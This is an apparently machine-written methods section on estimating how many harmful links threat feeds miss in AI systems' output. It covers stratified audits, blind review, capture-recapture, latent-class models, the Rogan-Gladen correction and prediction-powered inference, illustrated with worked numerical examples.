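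To compare AI search with Google, an evaluator should run every search over the same few days, save the results, and only then report the harmful links to all the companies at once. If one company hears about the test sites before the others, its product may improve on those sites.

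## Measuring the feeds' errors on a model's own output

To estimate how many harmful links the oracle missed, even with a well-built test set, the evaluator needs the oracle's recall on the output of the AI system under test. Published coverage figures don't measure that recall, so someone has to check a sample of the links without relying on the feeds.

### Why coverage doesn't carry over to AI output

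A feed's recall depends on the mix of threats. At the first check in *ReDence*, Safe Browsing blocked 44.1% of the sites that tried to steal credentials and 7.9% of the other scams. If nine in ten of a chatbot's harmful links lead to credential theft and the rest to other scams, those rates imply a recall of about 40%. For a shopping agent with only one in ten leading to credential theft, recall would be about 12%.

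AI systems also send people to different websites from ordinary search engines. Zhang and colleagues found that 37% of the domains in their study appeared only in AI search results, while 38% appeared in both AI and ordinary results. Some of the AI products favoured less popular sites. The median domain in Google's results ranked 746th in the world for traffic, compared with 3,805th for Gemini and 3,912th for Copilot, although ChatGPT's median was 713th. A site with few visitors has few people to report it, so feeds may be slower to list it, but the study didn't test this.

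The age of the threats differs too. When Chen and colleagues gave newer models prompts that named no scam site, at least one of three detectors flagged 7,134 URLs in the output, and 4,451 of these were missing from both of the lists that had supplied the seeds. The lists therefore covered only 38% of the flagged URLs, even though every prompt came from one of their entries. Scam databases usually accept only live sites, so any of these sites that had already gone offline may never be listed. Because the 7,134 URLs exclude any malicious ones that all three detectors missed, the 38% isn't a measure of the lists' recall.

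Some links have no flag because no scanner has ever checked them. Lu and Butler extracted 31,288 URLs from their collection of scam messages and found that VirusTotal had previously evaluated only a small fraction of them.

Some researchers avoid overclaiming by calling the hits "flagged" rather than "malicious". *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026), a study of online help for people whose abusers use technology against them, uses "flagged" for the hits among the 165,435 URLs it checked with VirusTotal. The term is accurate, but the number of harmful links is still unknown.

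### Drawing the sample

An audit starts by dividing the AI system's links into flagged and unflagged ones and drawing a random sample from each group. The flagged sample shows how many of the oracle's hits are real, and the unflagged sample shows how many threats the oracle missed.

Xiong and Zhang divided their agent skills more finely. They grouped the 122 flagged skills by which combination of scanners had flagged them, and the 154 unflagged ones by how much access each skill would give an agent. They then sampled 80 flagged and 100 unflagged skills, with at least one from every group, and weighted each sampled skill by the number of skills it represented.

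For links, it makes sense to sample more heavily from the kinds that feeds tend to miss, such as shops on new domains or pages on free website builders. Suppose 800 of 9,800 unflagged links are of these kinds, and reviewers check 250 of them and 250 of the other 9,000. They find 28 threats in the first sample and none in the second. The estimated number of missed threats is 28/250 × 800, or about 90. Pooling the samples would wrongly give 28/500 × 9,800, or about 549, because half the links checked came from the riskiest twelfth.

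The uneven sample gives reviewers 28 missed threats to study, when a plain random sample of 500 would probably have contained about five. But it measures the ordinary-looking links less precisely. Finding none in 250 is still consistent with a rate of up to about 1.2%, or 107 more missed threats among the 9,000. If reviewers had sampled only 50 from that group, finding none would be consistent with more than 500.

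The evaluator also has to account for URLs that cluster by domain. Five missed URLs from one scam domain are closer to one finding than to five, and counting them separately makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Sampling domains first, and then one or two URLs from each, avoids most of this problem. The evaluator can still weight each domain by how often the AI system produced it.

### Reviewing the links

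The first step is to save the evidence, because a page may be gone within hours. Xiong and Zhang had to rely on skill files saved in March 2026 because the public repository that held them was inaccessible by June.

Saving a page means contacting a site that may be dangerous. Chen and colleagues' crawler first requests basic information about the page from the server, with a strict time limit. It then downloads only text, such as HTML, and rejects program files. It removes the page's scripts before passing the text on. This is sensible for writing prompts, but an audit needs the scripts because they may cause the harm. To see what a visitor would see, the evaluator needs to open the page in an isolated virtual machine that holds no real accounts or passwords.

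Reviewers need a screenshot, the page's code, every redirect on the way to it, and the domain's registration date and owner if these are public. They also need to know what the page requests, such as a password, a card number, a download or access to a wallet. For a link inside a program, they need to know what the program sends there. The trader's script sent a private key, so a reviewer could have judged that address without any feed.

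The reviewers shouldn't see the feed's verdict. If they know a link has no detections, they may be less suspicious of it and miss the same threats as the feed, which would make the feed's recall look too high. It helps to mix flagged and unflagged links in random order and to turn off the browser's own warnings, since a warning page would show reviewers that a link has been flagged.

In Luo and colleagues' study of AI search engines, the people labelling links consulted detection platforms, so their review wasn't blind in this sense. A second person judged a URL only if the first couldn't decide, and a third then reviewed the results. This is a reasonable way to catch mistakes, but it doesn't show how often two people working separately would have agreed.

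Xiong and Zhang's two reviewers, who had seven and five years' experience, first judged every case separately, recording a decision, a risk level and their confidence. They could also choose "insufficient evidence". By the end, all 180 cases had a definite label, 69 of them "flag" and 111 "do not flag". An audit of web pages would probably leave more cases undecided, because the researchers had already excluded any skill with incomplete files.

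Agreement between reviewers needs a better measure than the share of identical answers, because most unflagged links are harmless. Suppose two reviewers each call five of 500 links harmful, but only two links are on both lists. They gave the same answer on 98.8% of the links, yet they agree on only two of the eight that either called harmful. Cohen's kappa is only 0.39.

Reviewers can also agree on a wrong verdict. Virus Bulletin's *How wise are crowds when assessing phishing websites?* (2008) describes how two researchers repeatedly checked PhishTank's records for changed verdicts. They found that members had wrongly voted 39 sites to be phishing and three phishing sites to be harmless, and that 12 of these 42 verdicts had at first been unanimous. Thirty of the wrongly listed sites belonged to legitimate banks. Forty-two is a tiny number compared with the 176,366 phishing URLs in Virus Bulletin's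 account, but it includes only the mistakes that PhishTank later reversed.

A language model could do the reviewing more cheaply, but it may share the oracle's weaknesses. Koc and colleagues point out that the reference labels in their data came almost entirely from GPT-5.5, and that one of the scanners they compared, SkillSpector, also relies partly on a language model. The labels and the scanner could therefore agree because they share a method rather than because both are right. It seems safer to have a model collect and summarise the evidence and let people decide.

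### Why checking only flagged links misleads

Reviewers with limited time may check only the links that the feed flags. This can give a good estimate of the feed's precision, but it finds none of the threats the feed missed, so recall appears to be 100%. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients whose first test was positive. Begg and Greenes published a standard correction for it in 1983.

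*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) explains the correction with an invented cancer scan. The scan is abnormal for 100 of 500 patients. Doctors biopsy 75 of those and find cancer in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find cancer in five. Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But one in eight of the biopsied patients with normal scans had cancer, which suggests the scan missed about 50 cases among all 400. Two-thirds of the biopsied patients with abnormal scans had cancer, which suggests about 67 cases among all 100. By this estimate, the scan detected about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

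The audit of agent skills would have gone wrong in a similar way if the reviewers had examined only flagged skills. The rates that Xiong and Zhang published imply that about 107 of the 276 skills deserved a closer look, and that no scanner had flagged about 37 of those. The best scanner, which used a language model, caught 61% of the 107, but it would have appeared to catch about 94% if those 37 had been left out.

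The correction assumes that the links people checked are typical of those they didn't. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, the share of positive results that are correct stays unbiased if only the test result determines who gets checked, but can be distorted if other information about the patient also affects that choice. A similar problem arises in an audit of links when reviewers choose unflagged links that look odd. They will find more threats than they would in a random sample, and the feed's recall will look too low.

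Checking the two groups differently also causes errors. If reviewers opened every flagged page in a virtual machine but judged unflagged pages by their addresses alone, they would overlook some threats the feeds missed. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes both recall and specificity look too high.

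### A worked example

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 URLs and the oracle flags 200 of them. Reviewers check a random sample of 100 flagged URLs and 500 unflagged ones.

| | All URLs | Checked | Harmful in the sample | Estimated harmful in total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 200 | 100 | 90 | 180 |
| Not flagged | 9,800 | 500 | 5 | 98 |

The oracle caught about 180 threats and missed about 98, so its recall is 180/278, or about 65%. Simply counting the harmful links that reviewers found would give a recall of 90/95, or 95%. The oracle's estimated specificity is 99.8%, because it flagged about 20 of the 9,722 harmless URLs.

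Almost all the uncertainty in recall comes from having found only five missed threats in the sample of 500. The 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 0.33% to 2.32%, or 32 to 227 missed threats among the 9,800, so recall could be anywhere from 44% to 85%. The flagged sample adds much less uncertainty. If the true precision were 82% instead of 90%, recall would fall only from 65% to about 63%.

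Checking more unflagged links narrows the interval, but slowly. If reviewers checked 2,000 and found 20 threats, the estimate would still be 65% and the interval would run from about 54% to 75%.

Even if none of the 500 sampled URLs were threats, the oracle could still have missed some. If 0.6% of the unflagged URLs were harmful, a random sample of 500 would contain none about 5% of the time. Finding none would therefore put the harmful share at no more than about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. At that limit, the oracle would have missed about 59 threats, and its recall would be 75%.

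The same result is much weaker evidence of high recall when an AI system rarely produces harmful links. If the oracle had caught only 18 threats instead of 180, finding no misses in a sample of 500 would still allow about 59 misses overall, and recall could be as low as 23%. Measuring the feed's recall on a safer system therefore requires a larger audit.

Cronin and Vickers found published medical studies that had overlooked this problem. One reported that a test for cervical cancer had 100% sensitivity, the medical term for recall, after correcting for verification bias. The study had found no cases that the test missed among the patients who received the definitive test, and one missed case would have lowered the estimate to 70%. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, doesn't solve this problem. If the original sample contains no missed threats, neither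 will any resample, so estimated recall will always be 100%. An exact binomial interval, like the ones above, avoids this.

Links that reviewers can't judge may affect the recall estimate more than sampling error does. Suppose that, besides finding the five threats, reviewers answered "cannot tell" for 15 of the 500 unflagged URLs. Counting all 15 as harmless leaves recall at 65%. Counting them all as harmful raises the estimated number of missed threats to 392 and lowers recall to 31%. Leaving them out gives about 64%, but this assumes that the unclear links are as likely to be harmful as the rest. That is doubtful, since someone may have deliberately made a page hard to judge. The evaluator should publish both extremes and use any remaining time to investigate the unclear cases.

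Reviewers' false alarms can distort the results as much. If reviewers wrongly flagged one harmless link in 100, they would report about five threats in a sample of 500 harmless links, so the missed threats in this example could all be reviewer mistakes. A second reviewer should therefore check each one. Mixing in some links already known for certain to be harmful or harmless would show how often reviewers make each kind of mistake.

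At ten minutes a link, the 600 checks would take one person 100 hours, and two independent reviewers would need 200.

### Capture-recapture

An easier check uses the overlap between two feeds to estimate how many threats both missed. Ecologists developed the method to estimate animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later count how many animals in a second catch have marks.

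Suppose one feed lists 120 of the threats in an AI system's output, a second lists 100, and 60 are on both lists. The first feed lists 60% of the second feed's threats. If it lists the same share of all threats, its 120 are 60% of the total, so the total is 200. In general, the estimate is n₁n₂/m, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers on each list and m is the number on both. The two feeds together list 160 different threats, so they miss about 40.

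Weaver and Collins applied the method to phishing in *Fishing for phishes* (2007), using two collections of phishing reports over 80 days. They grouped phishing pages into scams by similar behaviour, then estimated that the reports had captured about 40% of scams but 80% of the network blocks involved (a block is 256 neighbouring internet addresses). Estimates of a feed's coverage can therefore differ widely depending on whether they count scams or the networks that host them.

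The method assumes that being on one list doesn't change a threat's chance of being on the other. Feeds that copy from each other break this assumption. Suppose there are really 360 threats, and the first feed lists 120 of them. The second finds 60 on its own, including 20 that are also on the first list, and then copies another 40 from the first. It now lists 100 threats, 60 of them shared with the first, as before. The estimated total is still 200, so the first feed appears to have a recall of 60% when the true figure is 33%.

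The usual 95% confidence interval for these numbers runs from about 177 to 221, which excludes the true total of 360 because the interval accounts for chance but not for copying.

Two feeds can also overlap too much without sharing any data, because both find the easy threats. In the earlier example of 500 easy and 500 hard phishing pages, Feed A listed 400 pages and Feed B listed 350, with 240 in common. From these counts, capture-recapture estimates a total of 583 pages, when there are actually 1,000.

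Other errors push the estimate up. Two feeds that specialise in different scams will overlap little, even if both miss few threats in their own specialty. False alarms also raise the estimate, because feeds that work separately seldom flag the same harmless link. If 20 of the entries that appear only on the first list and 20 that appear only on the second were harmless, the correct estimate would be 100 × 80/60, or about 133 threats instead of 200. Reviewers should therefore check the flagged links before counting the overlap.

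Statistical models can allow for some of the dependence between feeds when there are three or more. But no number of feeds can reveal a kind of threat that none of them ever lists, such as a fake programming service that every maintainer overlooks. When the feeds probably share sources, the estimate is best read as a minimum. If even this minimum suggests many missed threats, the evaluator has a good reason to pay for an audit, but a low estimate doesn't make an audit unnecessary.

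### Latent-class models

Latent-class models estimate each detector's recall and specificity from the pattern of agreement between detectors, without reference labels. The "latent" class is an item's true status, which nobody observes. Hui and Walter introduced the approach for medical tests in 1980, and researchers now use it for animal diseases that have no perfect test, as in *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*.

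The original design needs two detectors and two groups of links with different harm rates. In each group, the evaluator counts the links flagged by both detectors, by only the first, by only the second, and by neither. The four counts add up to the size of the group, so each group supplies three independent numbers, or six in all. There are also six unknowns, because each detector has its own recall and specificity and each group has its own harm rate. The share of links in a group that both detectors flag is:

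R₁R₂h + (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂)(1 − h)

Here h is the group's harm rate, and R and S are each detector's recall and specificity. The first term is the harmful links that both detectors catch, and the second is the harmless links that both flag by mistake. With three detectors, a single group is enough, according to the rule in *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland*.

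The calculation assumes that each detector has the same recall and specificity in both groups. Two sets of banking questions with different harm rates would therefore be a better choice than one set of banking questions and one of shopping questions, because Safe Browsing catches fake bank pages far more often than fake shops.

It also assumes that the detectors' mistakes are independent, meaning that once the evaluator knows whether a link is harmful, one detector's verdict doesn't help predict the other's. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two reasons why this assumption often fails in medicine. Different tests may work in a similar way, and severe cases may be easier for every test to detect. Feeds have both problems, in addition to copying.

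When one feed copies another, the results can be badly wrong without any sign in the data. Suppose 100 of 1,000 links are harmful, and no feed flags a harmless one. Feed A lists 40 of the 100, and Feed B copies A exactly. Feed C works separately and lists 50, including 20 of A's 40. The table compares the true values with the estimates from a model that assumes all three feeds are independent.

| | Truth | Model's estimate |
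|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful links | 100 | 40 |
| Recall of A and B | 40% | 100% |
| Recall of C | 50% | 50% |
| False alarms from C | 0 | 30 |

Because A and B always agree, the model treats their verdict as the truth and counts the 30 threats that only C found as C's mistakes. These estimates reproduce the observed pattern of flags exactly, so checking the model's fit would not reveal the error.

Researchers can build dependence into the model, but the estimates then vary with the form they choose. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, reanalysed results from five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, in 320 patients. The estimated sensitivity of one test, growing the bacteria in a laboratory, ranged from 60% to 74% across models with different assumptions about dependence.

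Keddie and colleagues also simulated 1,000 sets of results for each of several situations in which they knew the truth. When tests were correlated among infected patients but the model assumed independence, the 95% intervals for one test's specificity contained the true value in only about 8% of the runs. When the model instead treated that imperfect test as perfect, the intervals for the other tests' specificity never contained the true value. They conclude that a latent-class model with a false assumption of independence is still much better than treating an imperfect test as the truth. An evaluation treats the feeds as the truth when it reports every flagged link as harmful.

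Half the patients in those simulations were infected, but harmful links are usually much rarer. With few harmful links, the data provide less information about recall, and the estimates depend more on the assumptions. Even a few reference labels can help. In the example with the copied feed, checking five of the 30 links that only C had flagged would expose the error, because all five would be harmful.

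## Correcting harm rates and comparing models

Once an audit has measured the oracle's recall and specificity, an evaluator can estimate the true rate from the apparent one. Chen and colleagues reported a rate of 4.24% for AI-written code, but the true rate could be 6.3% or 1.4%, depending on their detectors' errors, which nobody has measured on those programs.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). It estimates how many people have a disease when the test for it makes mistakes. An evaluator who relies on threat feeds similarly has to estimate how much AI output is harmful from feeds that make mistakes.

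Suppose a share h of an AI system's outputs is harmful. The oracle flags a fraction R of these, where R is its recall. It also wrongly flags a fraction 1 − S of the harmless outputs, where S is its specificity. The apparent rate p is the sum of the two:

p = Rh + (1 − S)(1 − h)

Collecting the terms in h gives p = (R + S − 1)h + (1 − S), and solving for h gives the correction:

h = (p + S − 1) / (R + S − 1)

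The numerator subtracts the false alarms that the oracle would raise if every output were harmless, and dividing by the denominator scales up the result to account for missed threats.

An apparent rate of 4.24% corrects to about 6.3% (0.0374/0.595) if recall is 60% and specificity is 99.5%, but to about 1.4% (0.0124/0.87) if recall is 90% and specificity is 97%. These recall and specificity values are assumptions, as are the others in the table.

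| Specificity | Recall 30% | Recall 60% | Recall 90% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 14.1% | 7.1% | 4.7% |
| 99.5% | 12.7% | 6.3% | 4.2% |
| 99% | 11.2% | 5.5% | 3.6% |
| 97% | 4.6% | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| 95% | −3.0% | −1.4% | −0.9% |

Checking a small sample of flagged programs would rule out much of this table. If the true rate is 6.3% and the first pair of error rates is right, 89% of the flagged programs are harmful. Under the second pair, only 30% are. Reviewers who checked 50 flagged programs would expect to find about 44 harmful ones in the first case and 15 in the second.

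The error rates must also apply to the same unit as the apparent rate. The 4.24% is a share of programs, and one program can contain several links. If the detectors wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless links, they will wrongly flag about 2.5% of programs that contain five harmless links each. At 60% recall, an evaluator who used the 99.5% specificity for links would get a corrected rate of 6.3%, but the right figure for such programs would be about 3.1%.

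### Impossible answers

The bottom row of the table is negative because an oracle with 95% specificity would flag about 5% of harmless programs by mistake, which is more than the 4.24% it flagged in total. The formula can also give rates above 100%, such as 150% for a recall of 3% and a specificity of 99.5%. If recall and specificity add up to 100%, the oracle flags harmful and harmless outputs equally often, so its flags carry no information and the formula divides by zero.

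In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) advise leaving out such impossible combinations when trying a range of assumed error rates. But when the error rates come from a small audit, a negative corrected rate may just be due to chance.

In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) counted how often four AI models recommended a film that wasn't in a fixed catalogue, and used one of the four, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to do the matching. The apparent rates were 0.6%, 1.2%, 2.0% and 2.7%, and after correction three of the four were below zero. His published error rates suggest this happened because those three were lower than the matcher's estimated false-alarm rate of 2.5%. That estimate came from one wrong rejection among the 40 audited films that were in the catalogue. One mistake in 40 is consistent with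 a true false-alarm rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 13%, so the audit was too small to correct rates this low. Ravikumar also blames the audit, but for including only three recommendations from outside the catalogue.

Some researchers replace a negative estimate with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does in a study of AI-written peer reviews. This is reasonable for a headline figure, since a harm rate can't be negative. But readers may take a zero on its own to mean the system is safe, so the evaluator should also give the original estimate and its interval.

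### Including the audit's uncertainty

A harm rate based on a million lookups can look very precise even when the audit behind it is small. If recall comes from m harmful outputs, specificity from r harmless ones, and the apparent rate from n outputs, the approximate variance of the corrected rate is:

[p(1 − p)/n + h²R(1 − R)/m + (1 − h)²S(1 − S)/r] / (R + S − 1)²

Chen and colleagues tested about a million programs. If those programs were independent, the 95% interval for the apparent rate would run from 4.20% to 4.28%. If an audit of 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless programs had found 60% recall and 99.5% specificity, the corrected rate would be 6.3%, with an interval from about 5.1% to 7.5%. Nearly all of that width comes from uncertainty in the audit, so looking up another million programs would hardly narrow the interval.

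Specificity often matters most when harm is rare. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate is 2.4% with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a prevalence anywhere from zero to nearly 10%. About four fifths of the variance comes from the specificity estimate, which was based on 32 women without HIV, one of whom had tested positive.

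Much of the recent work concerns AI judges, language models that grade other models' answers. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this interval on chatbot comparisons for which they had human votes. Their 95% intervals contained the right answer in 95% to 99% of trials, depending on the model. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which would be too wide to be useful for a harm rate of a few percent.

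The formula treats every output as independent, but harmful links cluster by domain. The evaluator can account for this with a bootstrap that repeatedly redraws whole domains and the audit results, recalculating the corrected rate each time. The study of AI reviewers used a similar bootstrap, redrawing whole papers instead of single comments.

If the audit sampled flagged and unflagged links from the same AI system, there is a more direct way to calculate the corrected rate. In the last section's worked example, the oracle flagged 200 of 10,000 URLs. Reviewers' checks implied that 180 of those were harmful and that the oracle had missed another 98. The corrected rate is therefore 278/10,000, or 2.8%, compared with an apparent rate of 2%. Putting the audit's recall and specificity into the Rogan-Gladen formula gives the same 2.8%. The interval for the missed threats ran from 32 to 227, so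 the corrected rate is between about 2.1% and 4.1%.

The Rogan-Gladen formula is more useful when the error rates come from another source, such as an earlier audit. The correction is then valid only if recall and specificity are the same in that source as in the data being corrected.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines a small audit with many lookups, without estimating recall or specificity. The evaluator draws a random sample of outputs for review, subtracts the oracle's harm rate in that sample from the reviewers' rate, and adds the difference to the oracle's rate on the remaining outputs.

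Suppose reviewers check 1,000 random outputs and find 60 harmful ones. The oracle flags 41 of the 1,000: 36 of the harmful outputs and 5 harmless ones. Its rate in the audit is 4.1%, which is 1.9 percentage points below the reviewers' 6.0%. Among another 10,000 outputs that nobody has reviewed, the oracle flags 4.0%. The PPI estimate adds the 1.9 points to that rate, giving 5.9%.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
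|---|---:|---:|
| Lookups only | 4.0% | 3.6–4.4% |
| Audit only | 6.0% | 4.5–7.5% |
| PPI | 5.9% | 4.8–7.0% |

The lookups alone give the narrowest interval, but it is centered on the wrong harm rate. PPI gives a narrower interval than the audit alone because the oracle's flags account for some of the variation in harm. Here, the added precision is equivalent to reviewing about 1,700 outputs instead of 1,000.

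When the lookups agree poorly with the reviewers, plain PPI can be less precise than the audit alone. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the lookups less weight. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples when the audit is a random sample of the same outputs.

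Feeds may often be too weak for PPI to help much. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests that an AI judge is worth using when the squared correlation between its scores and people's is at least 0.4, and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. The squared correlation is about 0.5 for the oracle in the example, but it would be only about 0.1 for a feed with 16% recall and 99.5% specificity if 6% of outputs were harmful. Several counts of Safe Browsing's coverage were close to 16%, so an evaluator with a similar feed should rely mainly on the audit.

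Arawjo's software also requires at least 15 human labels. The minimum needs to be far higher for harmful links, because if 6% of outputs are harmful, a random sample of 15 has about a 40% chance of containing none.

A plain random sample wastes much of the reviewers' time on harmless outputs. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, describe a version of random sampling that gives some outputs a higher chance of review than others. If each flagged link has a one in two chance of review and each unflagged link one in 20, a reviewed unflagged link counts ten times as much as a reviewed flagged one. The estimate stays unbiased as long as the evaluator sets these chances in advance and draws the links at random, and the reviewers judge them correctly.

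PPI gives a wrong estimate when the audited outputs have a different harm rate from the outputs being measured. Suppose the oracle has 60% recall and 99.5% specificity everywhere, and the audit uses difficult prompts that produce 30% harmful outputs. The oracle flags 18.35% of the audited outputs, so PPI adds 11.65 points to the flagged rate. For ordinary prompts with a true harm rate of 6%, the resulting estimate is nearly 16%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would get 6% right, which is why Lee, Zeng and colleagues prefer it when the audit and the test differ. But difficult prompts may also lead to scams that are harder to detect, and then neither method is reliable.

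### Bounds when there is no audit

Lookups alone put no limits on what the true harm rate could be. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves this for AI judges. A judge might give positive verdicts equally often for true and false cases, and any harm rate from 0% to 100% would then fit the data. Adding more judges doesn't help if they might all share the same errors.

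An evaluator who is willing to set minimum values for recall and specificity can still calculate a range. If recall is at least a and specificity is at least b, then:

(p + b − 1)/b ≤ h ≤ p/a

The upper limit assumes that every flag is right, and the lower limit assumes that the oracle missed nothing. If the apparent rate is 4.24%, recall is at least 30% and specificity is at least 98%, the true rate is between 2.3% and 14.1%. If the evaluator assumes only that specificity is at least 95%, the lower limit is negative and is set to zero.

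Checking a few flagged links can replace one of these assumptions. If reviewers find that 90 of 100 randomly chosen flagged programs are harmful, precision is probably at least 82%. The true rate is then at least 82% of 4.24%, or about 3.5%, no matter how many threats the oracle missed.

We can get an upper limit on the harm rate by assuming a range for recall, as Stoye (2020) recommends in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*. Assuming instead that between 1% and 5% of unflagged links are harmful would rule out a safe AI system before the test begins. Stoye criticises a similar assumption in early estimates of Covid-19 infections, which took 10% to 40% of negative results to be wrong. With that assumption, the lower limit could never reach zero and the upper limit could never fall below 40%, even if every test came back negative.

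Published coverage figures can suggest a range for recall, but the range should be wide because coverage differs so much between kinds of threat. When a small audit exists, the range can come from that instead. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use the audit to rule out implausible error rates and then find the harm rate that best fits both the audit and the lookups. The resulting estimate is slightly biased but varies less. Its average squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of simpler methods, which is too small a gain to replace a larger audit.

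### How unequal recall reverses a ranking

Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 prompts, with one link in each answer. Model A gives 90 links to phishing pages on the criminals' own domains and 10 to pages on free website builders. Model B gives 40 and 120. Saha Roy and colleagues found that Safe Browsing listed 74.2% of self-hosted phishing URLs and 18.4% of free-hosted ones. At those rates the results would be:

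| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Self-hosted phishing links | 90 | 40 |
| Free-hosted phishing links | 10 | 120 |
| All harmful links | 100 | 160 |
| Flagged | about 69 | about 52 |
| Recall | 69% | 32% |

Model B gave 60% more harmful links but got fewer flags, so it looks safer. Correcting both models' counts with the same recall doesn't change this ranking, because it divides both counts by the same number.

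With these numbers of links, the ranking reverses whenever the feed lists fewer than about 34% of the free-hosted pages. The 18.4% is the low end of a range, since other figures in the same study imply 45%. At 45%, B would get about 84 flags and A about 71, which is the right order but makes the gap look much smaller than it is.

A paired significance test such as McNemar's doesn't detect the problem, because it compares only the feed's verdicts. When B gives a free-hosted phishing link that the feed misses and A gives a harmless link, the test records no difference. More data makes the result more misleading. With 10,000 prompts in the same proportions, A would get 686 flags and B 518. If no prompt led both models to a flagged link, chance would produce a split that uneven less than once in 500,000 tries. The feed does flag A more often, but a reader would probably conclude that A is more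 dangerous.

When false alarms are rare, the ranking of two models reverses only if the ratio of their recalls is larger than the ratio of their apparent rates. On the benchmark of difficult prompts by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 47.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 12.9%. To reverse their order, the detectors' recall would have to be more than 3.7 times as high for DeepSeek as for Gemini, which seems unlikely when both answered the same prompts. GPT-5's rate was about 22%, so a ratio of 1.7 would be enough to reverse its order with Gemini. Chen and colleagues report that the advantage of the top two models is statistically significant, but that doesn't rule out a difference in recall.

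Studies of AI judges have found real reversals. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. An AI judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, and its scores put Gemma behind:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
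| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one audit for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate audits | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate audits | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction increased the error, and its interval gave no sign of the problem. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated Gemma's lead, and its interval also missed the true value.

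Ameur and colleagues got a similar result with four simulated AI agents. The shared correction ranked the agents incorrectly in all 250 runs and was off by as much as 24.5 percentage points for one agent. A small audit couldn't have caused these errors, because the correction used the judge's exact average error rates. With random audits of each agent's own outputs, a single estimate was typically off by about two points, but the average error over the 250 runs was under 0.3 points for every agent.

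Fiedler suggests comparing the judge's recall and specificity for each model before sharing an audit. A clear difference is a good reason not to share one, but finding no clear difference doesn't make sharing safe. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the judge's error rates for them didn't differ clearly, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

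To audit models A and B separately, reviewers check 300 of each model's unflagged answers. They would typically find about 10 missed threats for A and 34 for B. If all the flags are right, the estimated totals are about 100 harmful links for A (interval 84 to 125) and 159 for B (interval 128 to 199). The intervals don't overlap, so the evaluator can say that B is more dangerous. With only 100 checks per model, the intervals would overlap widely.

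The evaluator should decide the size of the audit in advance, because ordinary confidence intervals don't account for checking repeatedly and stopping once two intervals no longer overlap. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 outputs and recalculated the 95% interval after every output. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. Intervals called confidence sequences do account for repeated checks, but they are wider.

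When many models are compared, some will be too close to rank reliably. Ameur and colleagues recommend reporting a range of ranks for each model, such as "second to fourth". If three models have overlapping intervals, listing them in a strict order would overstate how certain the ranking is.

### Comparing results over time

A harm rate can change because the AI system has changed, because the feed has changed, or both. A feed may add sources or drop offline pages, and a detector may close altogether. The evaluator can separate some of these effects by looking up the old outputs again on the same day as the new ones. In this invented example, an evaluator tests a system in January and again in July:

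| | Looked up in January | Looked up in July |
|---|---:|---:|
| January outputs | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| July outputs | | 4.0% |

The harm rate seems to have fallen from 5.0% in January to 4.0% in July when each test's links are checked against the feed at the time. Checking both sets of links against the July feed instead shows a rise from 3.5% to 4.0%. The January rate is lower in this comparison because the feed has dropped some of the January links since the first test, perhaps because those sites have gone offline.

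The July lookups aren't a fair comparison either, because the feed has had six months to list or delist the January links and no time to do so for the July ones. If the old model is still available, the best solution is to run both models again on the same prompts and look up all the links after the same delay. If it isn't, the evaluator needs a separate audit for each period, based on pages saved at the time. Suppose the audits put recall at 50% for the January outputs at the first lookup and 32% for the July outputs. Ignoring false alarms, the true rate rose from 10% to 12.5%.

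A second lookup would also have helped explain why GPT-4o's rate on the benchmark of difficult prompts fell from 100% to 50% in about two months. If the detectors had still flagged all the original programs in November, a change in the feeds couldn't have caused the drop.

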